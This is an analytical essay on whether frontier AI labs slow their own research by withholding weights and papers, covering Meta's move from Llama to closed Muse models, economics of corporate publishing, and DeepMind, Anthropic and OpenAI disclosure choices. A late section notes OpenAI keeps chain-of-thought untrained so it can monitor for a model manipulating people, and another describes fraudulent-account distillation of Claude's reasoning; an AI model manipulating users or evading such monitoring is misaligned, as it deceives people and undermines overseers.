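Zuckerberg set out the argument in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama family. Zuckerberg, in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system. In the early days of high-performance computing, each big technology company paid for its own closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux caught on because it was cheaper and anyone could modify it, and outsiders' work eventually made it better than the closed versions. Zuckerberg expected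 AI to go the same way. Llama 2 had only matched older models, but Llama 3 competed with the best, and he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. (He called Llama "open source", though Meta released the weights and not the training data.)

People often asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would lose its technical lead by giving Llama away. He replied that Meta needed an ecosystem of tools, efficiency improvements and chip support around Llama, which nobody would build for a model that only Meta used. He also expected competitors to stay so close to Meta that releasing any one model would help them little. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so releasing the weights didn't reduce its revenue, whereas it would have reduced OpenAI's.

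His last reason was that Meta had benefited from openness before. Meta publishes its server and data-centre designs through the Open Compute Project, and he said this had saved it billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them. Meta had also gained from outsiders' improvements to PyTorch, its free software for building neural networks.

### Which of these benefits would speed up research

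Most of these benefits wouldn't make Meta's next model arrive sooner. The Open Compute Project makes servers cheaper because manufacturers who build one design for many customers can charge less. An industry standard also gives Meta bargaining power. Zuckerberg complained in the same letter that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want another company to control the AI that Meta's products would depend on. Both benefits are worth a lot of money to Meta.

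PyTorch is the better precedent for research. Academics release new methods as PyTorch code, so Meta's researchers can try them the same day. FlashAttention, which Meta used in Llama, came out as a free PyTorch add-on. Outsiders can also send Meta corrections to PyTorch's source code, and Meta can merge them into the next version. Meta couldn't merge outsiders' improvements to Llama 2's weights into Llama 3, because it trained Llama 3 from scratch. It could only learn how outsiders had made the improvements, and those without Meta's data or chips can't test changes to pre-training.

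More efficient serving can speed up research by freeing chips. Suppose Meta used 60% of its AI chips to answer users' questions, and outsiders' software cut the number needed by a third. The share left for research would rise from 40% to 60%. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, Meta's progress would be 20% faster. These shares are invented, but the example shows that a large saving could matter to research.

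In the five-lab example, if four labs are secretive and only Meta still publishes, Meta has 2.2 units of usable research and each rival has 2.9, so the rivals progress 15% faster. Any outside work on Llama would speed Meta up, but it would have to add 0.7 units, or 70% as much as all of Meta's own research, for Meta to keep up with its rivals. If rivals could use half of the outside work too, Meta would need 1.4 units. The example exaggerates the handicap, since a company that releases weights still keeps a lot of its research private. If rivals could use only 60% of Meta's research, and none of the outside work, Meta would need just 0.3 units.

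### What came back into Llama

Zuckerberg's letter doesn't name any outside work that Meta had put back into a Llama model. The best candidate is the work on handling long texts by Reddit users who experimented on Llama models and later published YaRN. Meta went on to use similar methods in Code Llama and Llama 3.1.

Even this example is weaker than it looks. Meta may have found Code Llama's method independently. The Reddit users were also working before Llama 2 came out, when Meta gave weights only to approved researchers, so many of them were presumably using leaked copies. And they posted their results publicly, so Meta's rivals could use them as soon as Meta could.

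Other outside ideas used in Llama did not depend on its open weights. Meta trained Llama 3 to give better answers partly with direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers had published in 2023. The usual form of RLHF first trains a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips that step and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The Stanford team had tested it on other models, so Meta would have had the method even if Llama had been closed.

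The outside work that clearly depended on Llama's weights is mostly software for running models. In 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run the first Llama on a laptop, and it became one of the standard free programs for running models on ordinary computers. Zuckerberg wanted this kind of ecosystem, but it now supports nearly every open model, including those from Meta's Chinese competitors.

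Those competitors used Llama's design and models as well as its software. DeepSeek's first language model, from late 2023, largely followed Llama's design. DeepSeek also built two of the smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 from Llama models. It published R1's method, so Meta got something in return, although the method was available to everyone else too.

### From Llama 4 to the Muse models

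Zuckerberg's forecast failed within a year. Llama 3.1 405B had roughly matched the best closed models in mid-2024, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, got a middling reaction from users and on independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Part of the trouble was a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Meta had entered a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower.

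Meta had also previewed Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model that was still in training. When an analyst asked about it on an earnings call that July, Zuckerberg declined to discuss the roadmap and mentioned a future Llama 4.1 instead. Meta released neither model. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026, as Meta's first AI model in a year.

| Date | Model | Weights |
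|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free to download |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Free to download |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Free to download |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Free to download, permissive licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
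| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Free to download, restrictive licence |

Muse Spark was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, independent tests showed it closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though it was still weak at coding and agent tasks.

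Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains how the company measured its progress after nine months of changes to the model's architecture, optimiser and choice of training data. Its researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a curve relating training compute to performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick's recipe needed to reach the same performance.

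That is a large gain for one year, since estimates for the whole field range from about threefold to tenfold. Some of it was probably catching up, because Maverick was already behind the frontier. Meta also said Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". These were presumably open-weight models, since outsiders can't run this test on closed ones.

Six months later, Meta released *Muse Wonder* (2026), a closed model built on a larger base and trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed the Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Meta came much closer to leading the industry with closed models in 2026 than it had with Llama in 2025.

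### How the reasons changed

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said on a podcast the year before that a big enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Nolan, 2025).

He gave investors a commercial reason on the same day. According to the transcript that Meta (2025) published, he said his thinking on open source hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never released everything. But some models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those was "primarily just helping competitors". This follows from his 2024 argument that outsiders would improve Llama. Those outsiders mostly had modest hardware, so fewer of them can work on a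 model as it gets bigger, while rival labs have the hardware to study a model of any size.

Zuckerberg's claim that Meta loses little by releasing a model changed more sharply. In 2024 he argued that Meta had no great lead to lose because AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. In August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he still held that companies copy each other this quickly, but he concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model or the best one at a given price. At the recent pace, a two-month lead is about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

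The two conclusions are consistent because Meta had changed its business. In 2024 it didn't sell access to models, so a short lead earned it little directly. By July 2026 it was charging developers for Muse Spark 1.1, at prices low enough that *Meta Sparks A Price War* said rivals might have to cut theirs. A company that sells a model loses customers if others can offer it too.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay still strongly supports open models. He now argues that spreading AI widely stops any one company, government or AI system from gaining too much power, and that America and its allies need to lead in open models. He no longer says that outsiders' work will put Meta's models ahead. He also writes that Meta will resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". If Meta had thought open weights were an important source of research progress, it would have had more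 reason to release them while its new lab was struggling to catch up.

### A partial return to open weights

Muse Glimmer, the first open Muse model, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta trained it on the outputs of the closed Muse Spark. Anyone can use Glimmer commercially.

Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training to make it harder to misuse. Muse Spark 1.2 was on sale by 10 August, and the weights came out 66 days later, on 15 October. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. The delay matches the two-month lead that Zuckerberg considers so valuable, though the safety training may also explain it. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model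 Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports Wang's stated policy that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Meta also protects its sales through the licence. Lambert explains that a company making more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can use the model in a product. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use the model to write training data. The licence allows internal research. Lambert expects many users to ignore the restrictions, but thinks they are an unnecessary risk for Meta, which is trying to win developers back.

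The ecosystem Zuckerberg described in his 2024 letter was ready for this release. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) lists seven free programs, including llama.cpp, that could run the model on the first day, with support for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. The model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta contributed some of this software, including new code that runs individual steps of the calculation up to 3.95 times as fast as before. On one AMD chip, however, the whole model ran only 3% faster, because those steps take up a small part of the total time.

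Outsiders had built these programs for Llama and other companies' open models, and they kept improving them during the months when Meta released no weights. Meta therefore still had much of the ecosystem's benefit. The first secretive lab in the five-lab example has the same advantage, but with papers instead of software.

Meta has other reasons to release weights. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese models of similar size and performance, which helps Meta set standards. Nolan suggests that the policy distinguishes Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives it an argument to make to politicians. Kitson connects the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption would explain the release of Glimmer, which has a permissive licence, better than the release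 of Muse Spark Open.

### Comparing Meta with itself

Meta built Muse Spark before it had withheld any major model, so its decision in April 2026 not to release Muse Spark can't have made the model better. Llama 4's weights were public throughout that work, so outsiders could work on them and Meta could use whatever they found. The dates therefore don't support the simplest reading of Meta's record, that openness held the company back and closing its models let it catch up. Closing could only have helped later models, by bringing in revenue or by denying rivals a model to learn from.

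Meta's position relative to the frontier also changed a lot while it kept releasing open weights. Llama 2 was well behind, Llama 3.1 405B roughly caught up, and Llama 4 fell behind again. Something other than a change in openness caused those swings, and something similar could have caused the recovery.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Wang in charge of its new AI division. It also spent heavily on recruiting well-known researchers from other labs. Zuckerberg told investors that frontier research works best in the smallest group that can hold the whole project in their heads. Meta also says it rebuilt its methods from first principles, starting in mid-2025.

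Spending could account for more of the change than openness could. Meta's capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024, and an analyst on the July 2025 call took the company's guidance to mean more than $100 billion in 2026. If research compute grew in proportion, by about 2.5 times, Greenblatt's formula implies that the extra chips alone would make software progress about 50% faster. Being the only open lab in the five-lab example puts a lab at a 15% speed disadvantage, which would be hard to notice next to that gain. Not all of the money went into research chips, but even half of the gain would be larger than the disadvantage.

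The record counts against Zuckerberg's strongest claim in 2024, that outsiders' work would make Llama better than the closed models. Outsiders had free access to some of the best open weights for two years, but very little of what they found is traceable in Meta's later models. Meta knows better than anyone how much outside work it used, and it chose to keep its best models closed once it could sell them. That choice suggests Meta valued outside contributions less than a short lead over its competitors, though it may have just needed the revenue.

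Meta's record is harder to interpret as evidence on whether labs slow themselves down when they stop sharing. Meta sped up after it closed its models, so any loss from closing them was smaller than the gains from money, staff and new methods. But Meta could still read the detailed reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese labs were publishing on how they built their models. Its progress since April 2026 matches what the five-lab model predicts for a lab that stops sharing while others continue. That progress is almost no evidence of how fast Meta would move if those labs stopped too.

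## Why research firms keep publishing

In the five-lab model, a lab loses nothing by not publishing, so it has no reason to publish. Yet companies in chemicals, drugs and electronics published research for decades, and AI companies did so until recently. Economists have suggested that publishing may help a firm's staff learn from outside work and may attract good scientists for less money. If either benefit is large, a lab that stops publishing slows itself, as the objection claims, even if other labs keep publishing.

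### Doing research in order to understand it

Not everyone who reads a published paper can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

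Firms build up this background knowledge largely as a by-product of their own research, so research pays them twice. In the notation of the five-lab example, Cohen and Levinthal's model looks roughly like this:

*U* = *R* + γ × (*s* × the rivals' total research + outside science)

Here γ is the lab's absorptive capacity, a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with the lab's own research *R*. Outside science means work from universities and government laboratories.

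Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each do one unit of research and share all of it, and that universities contribute nothing. Suppose also that γ, the fraction of other labs' research that a lab can use, is 0.8 for a lab doing one unit and 0.5 for a lab doing half a unit. A lab that halves its research then drops from 4.2 usable units to 2.5, a loss of about 40%. If it could use all the shared research however little it did itself, it would drop only from 5 units to 4.5.

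Publishing doesn't appear in the formula. A lab that does as much research as before but keeps it all secret has the same *R*, and therefore the same γ, so it can use other people's papers as well as before. The simplest form of the argument that secretive labs reduce their own absorptive capacity, and so slow themselves, therefore fails. Anthropic may be an example of a lab that keeps research secret and can still build on others' work, if it did reproduce the approach behind OpenAI's o1 within about two weeks. Cohen and Levinthal call a firm that can respond this quickly to a competitor's advance a "fast second", and think that some firms do basic research partly to be able to do this.

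Secrecy could still lower γ indirectly, because absorptive capacity also depends on how well knowledge spreads between a firm's own teams. If a lab guards against leaks by limiting which employees see which results, an outside idea is less likely to reach the person who could use it. Isolation can have a similar effect, because people who all share the same specialised language and assumptions work together easily but may overlook or reject ideas from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that project teams talk less with outsiders the longer they have worked together.

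AI researchers often change employers and bring new ideas with them. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because newcomers need a long time to learn how the firm works. They may need less time in AI. Meta's new division, which recruited many people from other labs, built Muse Spark in about nine months, though Meta already had plenty of experienced staff.

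### When rivals have less to teach

Absorptive capacity matters more for how much research a lab chooses to do. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks also give firms a reason to do more research, whereas economists had usually assumed that leaks only discourage it. The more there is to learn from rivals, the more a firm gains by employing people who can learn it.

They expected this incentive to be strongest where outside knowledge is hard to absorb because findings build on earlier ones, the field moves fast and much of the know-how is unwritten. AI fits that description well. To test the idea, they compared research spending, as a share of sales, in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey of research managers. Firms spent more where managers rated basic sciences such as physics as relevant to their industry, but not where applied sciences such as metallurgy were relevant.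 The researchers had expected this because applied findings take less work to adapt.

In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research in the lines of business where findings leaked to competitors more easily. The estimates were only borderline significant under one of the statistical methods, and the data are a snapshot from 1975 to 1977, so they can't show what happens when an industry becomes more secretive. But if AI labs also do research partly to understand their rivals' findings, a general move to secrecy would remove one reason to do it. That weakens the argument that secrecy speeds up progress by making research more profitable. The effect is unlikely to be large for frontier labs, which have far stronger reasons to do research.

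### Papers as a way into the conversation

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990, reprinted in a 2009 collection of his work), the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why private firms fund basic research when others can use so much of it. According to AcaWiki's summary, one of his answers is that taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to stay in touch with it.

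Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, suggests that publishing helps a firm's researchers barter for knowledge with researchers at other organisations. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A paper shows outsiders that a firm's staff have such know-how and builds the reputation they need to trade. For example, an engineer who has worked out why large training runs become unstable is more likely to tell someone who can offer a useful tip in return, and a good paper is evidence that the other person can.

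If Hicks is right, outsiders might stop sharing information with a lab that stops publishing. But a lab with a top-ranked chatbot hardly needs papers to show that its staff have useful knowledge. Papers should matter much more to a little-known group, such as the Reddit users who went on to write YaRN, or a Chinese lab whose models few people had heard of. This would help explain why labs tend to publish while they are catching up and publish less once they are famous. Leading labs also still seem to trade information, since breakthroughs reportedly spread informally among them. Banning employees from discussing methods with outsiders would reduce this trade more than banning papers would, if employees obeyed.

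Some recent evidence suggests that firms don't learn much from papers. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that companies responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge alone, but that people trained at universities did make firms more innovative. If AI labs also absorb science mainly by hiring the people who know it, recruitment matters more as a reason to publish than reputation among other organisations.

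### What scientists give up to publish

It is hard to measure how much scientists value the freedom to publish, because the ablest scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Comparing salaries across different people can therefore make it look as if scientists give up no pay for that freedom. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received, including those they turned down. Differences in pay between offers to the same biologist can't come from differences in ability.

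Job offers that gave more room for science, such as permission to publish, paid less. This held when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities, so it doesn't simply reflect low academic salaries. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person. The figure usually quoted from the study is that jobs that let scientists publish paid about 25% less.

A firm that has been paying $75,000 with the right to publish would then have to offer $100,000 without it, a third more. The effect on a lab's research depends on how the lab covers the increase. Suppose salaries take a fifth of its research budget and compute takes the rest. If the lab keeps all its staff and buys 8% less compute, its research slows by about 4%, according to Greenblatt's formula for software progress. If it holds the salary budget fixed and employs a quarter fewer people, its research slows by about 15%. These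 budget shares are invented, but the first case is probably more realistic because frontier labs spend so heavily on compute.

The pay that researchers give up to be able to publish may be a smaller share of salary in AI than among Stern's biologists. A postdoctoral biologist who might want to return to a university needs papers, but for an AI researcher, a few years at OpenAI or Anthropic may be as good a credential as a list of publications. Stern's discount is also an average, and a closed lab can hire the people who care least about publishing without paying them extra.

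### Companies that published less

Large American companies cut back on publishing long before the AI labs did. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched 452,297 papers to several thousand listed firms from 1980 to 2006. Among firms that published at all, the average number of papers per year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new firms that had never published much. But firms already publishing in the early 1980s also published less, by about a quarter per decade, and the fall was largely confined to better journals and highly cited papers. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents more than quadrupled between 1992 and 2006.

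Arora and colleagues think that most of these companies were doing less research, not hiding more of it, so this is weaker evidence than it first seems that firms can stop publishing without much harm. They base their view on share prices. If firms had valued research as much as ever but become warier of disclosing it, a scientific reputation would have become harder to build, and investors should have put a higher value on firms that already had one. Instead, the value investors placed on a firm's past papers fell, while the value they placed on its patents held steady. Research, as opposed to development, also fell from 28% of US corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009, according to government figures. Arora and colleagues can't rule out a change in publishing habits, but it fits the evidence less well.

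Frontier AI labs publish less while doing far more research. The older companies could cut back on research because universities and start-ups increasingly supplied them with inventions, but AI labs can't rely on universities for experiments that cost millions of dollars.

The 1920s and 1930s may be a better precedent. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) reports that large American firms built up their own research in that period because inventions increasingly relied on science and universities couldn't meet the firms' needs. They invested most in the disciplines where American universities lagged, and those that did so had more novel patents and high market values. A firm can therefore use its own research to replace outside science as well as to understand it, and the more a lab replaces, the less it loses when others stop publishing.

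### What rivals do with a firm's papers

The most direct evidence on why firms hold back from publishing comes from patents, which list the papers an invention drew on. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) linked 800,000 company papers to the patents that cited them, for 3,807 American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. It counted citations in a firm's own patents as use by the firm and citations in other firms' patents as leaks, which it weighted more heavily the more closely the two firms competed.

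Firms published more after using their own research and less after rivals used it. A promising field could distort this result by raising both a firm's output and its rivals' citations of its work. The researchers therefore used differences in R&D tax credits, which change how much rivals invent for reasons unrelated to the science, and the estimated effect of rivals' use became larger. For an average firm, one more use by a rival reduced output by about 0.2 papers a year, and one more use by the firm itself raised it by about 0.3. At those rates, three uses by close rivals would offset two by the firm itself.

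It is hard for a firm to publish only the findings that competitors don't want, because useful findings tend to be useful to everyone. Papers that a firm's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers. Firms also seem to benefit from their rivals' papers, since a firm's market value tended to be higher when its competitors had published more and lower when they had patented more. The five-lab model has the same free-rider problem.

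The study measures research by papers, so it can't distinguish a firm that did less research from one that wrote less of it up. In the published version (2021), the researchers conclude that firms that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science are likely to shift spending from research to development. AI labs could instead keep doing the research and stop publishing it. They grew more secretive after ChatGPT, when a lab could lose customers by helping a rival, which fits the pattern.

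### Hiring for a closed lab

The first lab to become secretive should have lost the most recruits. When OpenAI did so, a researcher who objected could still go to a company that published more. As other labs followed, researchers had fewer open employers to choose from, so secrecy should have driven away fewer recruits. In contrast, the loss from not being able to read other labs' papers grows with each lab that becomes secretive.

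Frontier labs have added staff so quickly that they don't seem to have had much trouble hiring. But headcounts don't show which researchers turned the labs down, or how much extra the labs paid to persuade others.

Pay comparisons between labs are no more conclusive. Stern's discount would explain at most a third of the gap in early-career pay between OpenAI or Anthropic and DeepSeek, which publishes far more. The comparison also has the flaw Stern set out to avoid, because these labs hire different people, in different countries and with very different budgets. A better test would be to ask researchers with several offers how much more the closed labs had offered them. Resignations are also hard to interpret, because people usually leave for several reasons, and someone who moves from one closed lab to another probably did not leave over secrecy.

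Access to compute probably makes up for much of what researchers lose by not publishing. Houssard cites research that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and other work describing a wide gap in computing power between companies and universities. The 70% probably reflects mostly years when companies still published their methods, so it doesn't measure how researchers feel about secrecy. But the median OpenAI researcher uses over half a million dollars' worth of AI in a working year, at list prices. A university can offer the freedom to publish but nothing like that budget, so a researcher who wants to test ideas on large models may not see joining a closed lab as a sacrifice.

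Closed labs probably lose some academic partners. Academics need publications to advance, so they have little reason to work on a project they can't write up. In Houssard's data, papers and code from teams that mixed company and university researchers did better than those from teams of either kind alone. A lab can hire academics instead, but then it has to pay for all of their time.

A lab can also get some of the benefit by publishing part of its work. Any good paper helps its authors' careers, but some papers help competitors much more than others. A lab that wants to attract scientists without helping its rivals should keep its training recipes secret and publish the research that is least useful for building a competing product, which includes much alignment research.

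## What frontier labs still publish and what they withhold

Frontier labs' publication choices give some evidence of how much secrecy hurts them. If a lab withholds a result, its managers presumably expect rivals' use of it to hurt the lab more than sharing it would help. But they are considering only one lab and one result. A lab can knowingly slow its own research because publishing would speed up its rivals even more, and it has no reason to consider what everyone else loses from its secrecy.

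### What a decision to withhold reveals

Suppose publishing a finding would save each rival *g* months of work, while outsiders' corrections and extensions would save the lab itself *b* months. Publishing moves the lab forward by *b* months but changes its lead by *b* − *g*, which is usually a loss. If the lab values a month of lead *w* times as much as a month of its own progress, it withholds the finding when *b* + *w*(*b* − *g*) is below zero, or

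*b* < *g* × *w* / (1 + *w*)

If publishing a finding would save each rival two months, a lab that values its lead and its own progress equally will withhold it unless publishing would also speed up its own work by at least one month. A lab that cares four times as much about its lead as about its progress will give up as much as 1.6 months of progress to keep the finding secret. Withholding findings therefore doesn't show that secrecy has little effect on a lab's own research, because it could be sensible even if it slowed the lab a good deal, as the objection claims.

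Some results also stay unpublished because writing a paper takes researchers' time. Reviewers have an incentive to block papers too, because managers are more likely to blame them for approving a paper that helps a rival than for blocking a useful paper nobody hears about.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to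 publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field, which confirms that the policy changed but not the reported terms.

The length of the embargo roughly indicates how long Google thinks a finding is worth guarding. At the recent pace, frontier models gain about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, and the best open-weight models have usually taken somewhat less time than that to catch up. But six months is a round number that probably didn't come from a calculation, and the embargo covers only papers that Google is willing to publish eventually, which excludes how it trains Gemini.

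Google had other reasons to hold papers back. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' claim that DeepMind suppressed work showing its own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing OpenAI's weaknesses might have helped OpenAI fix them, but publishing poor Gemini results would mainly have embarrassed Google, so not every withheld paper would have helped a rival build a better model.

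The embargo may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its staff. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It found that DeepMind hired about 12 for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have weakened the lab's appeal.

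However, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes its training methods. People who mainly wanted to publish would probably not have chosen either company. The staff Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, the prospect of valuable shares, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Still, DeepMind had once offered more scientific freedom than its competitors, and after it stopped, its researchers had less reason to turn down rivals' offers.

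### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's 2023 reason for withholding capabilities research was that it didn't want to speed up the field. A year later Albergotti reported that the company was holding back capabilities findings for competitive purposes. The difference matters because a lab that wants the whole field to move more slowly would withhold a finding even if publishing it would help the lab on balance, so we can't infer from its silence what it would lose to rivals by publishing.

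Some evidence suggests that the 2023 reason was sincere. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. But Anthropic was a small company then. By November 2026 it was selling the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company that is itself advancing the frontier can't be relying on secrecy alone to slow the field, so the competitive reason now explains its policy at least as well.

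Anthropic has also published safety methods that rivals could profit from. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles, which reduced Anthropic's dependence on human feedback and could do the same for any competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that such techniques are often economically valuable, so it gave up some commercial advantage for the sake of safety or its reputation. Outsiders can't check whether it keeps its promise to publish *all* of its safety research, since they don't know what it has left out.

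Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, but Anthropic didn't sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei opposes a ban but doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against. This is a reason to withhold weights even from people who will never compete with Anthropic, though withholding them also suits a company that sells access to closed models.

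### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning models write out a long chain of thought in ordinary text before they answer. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid this text from users. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the text for signs that a model was manipulating people. That requires the model to write freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the text to follow its policies, and it didn't want users to see the unaligned parts. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean preventing rivals from training their own models on the text.

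The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the chain of thought untrained, but not why it kept outsiders from reading it. DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning four months later. Competition therefore probably had a lot to do with OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought.

OpenAI was still hiding the text of its models' reasoning in 2026. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, customers who use GPT-5.5 pay for the hidden reasoning and can see how long it was. They can ask for a summary, though OpenAI may ask them to verify their organisation first. Customers who need the model to pick up its earlier reasoning in a later request can store an encrypted copy and send it back, but they can't read it.

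Rivals' attempts to obtain models' reasoning text are better evidence of its value than OpenAI's decision to hide it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

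Anthropic uses these accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts on their own models that month, according to Just Security. The Chinese labs would probably not have made these attempts if they could easily have produced equally good training data themselves.

Hiding the reasoning annoys customers such as Willison, who builds software with these models and called the decision a big step backwards. But it slows OpenAI's capabilities research very little, because few customers would have sent back improvements to its training methods. So although hidden reasoning is good evidence that labs have something rivals want, it is poor evidence that secrecy slows a lab's own research.

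OpenAI also releases the weights of some models. The gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) he hoped they would enable new kinds of research. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says that their post-training resembled that of o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its whole chain of thought and use that text to train another model.

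OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b helped other developers much less than it would have a year earlier. DeepSeek had already published a method for training reasoning models, and OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5, which was nearly eight months ahead of gpt-oss-120b at the recent pace of progress.

The July 2026 letter that OpenAI signed defends distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, which Willison found surprising. The letter distinguishes legitimate distillation from misappropriation, so OpenAI could sign it and still hide its models' reasoning.

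### Why labs publish anything useful

Labs publish many evaluations of how capable or dangerous their models are. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. They trained it on hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Reputation explains this kind of paper well, since OpenAI could use it to defend releasing gpt-oss, while a rival would learn little from it about building a better product.

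Regulation explains less of what labs publish. In March 2023, more than two years before the EU's AI Act applied to such models, OpenAI published a GPT-4 report that consisted mostly of capability and safety results. But a lab may publish to influence a law. Anthropic seems to have released its training compute figures for this reason, even though doing so somewhat weakened its competitive position. A company that cared only about its lead would probably have withheld them.

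Labs publish interpretability and other alignment research partly because it helps them hire, but Anthropic has another reason. If alignment turns out to be close to impossible, Anthropic sees its role as providing evidence of this and warning the world's institutions so that they can stop the development of dangerous AI, and it couldn't persuade them with evidence it kept secret.

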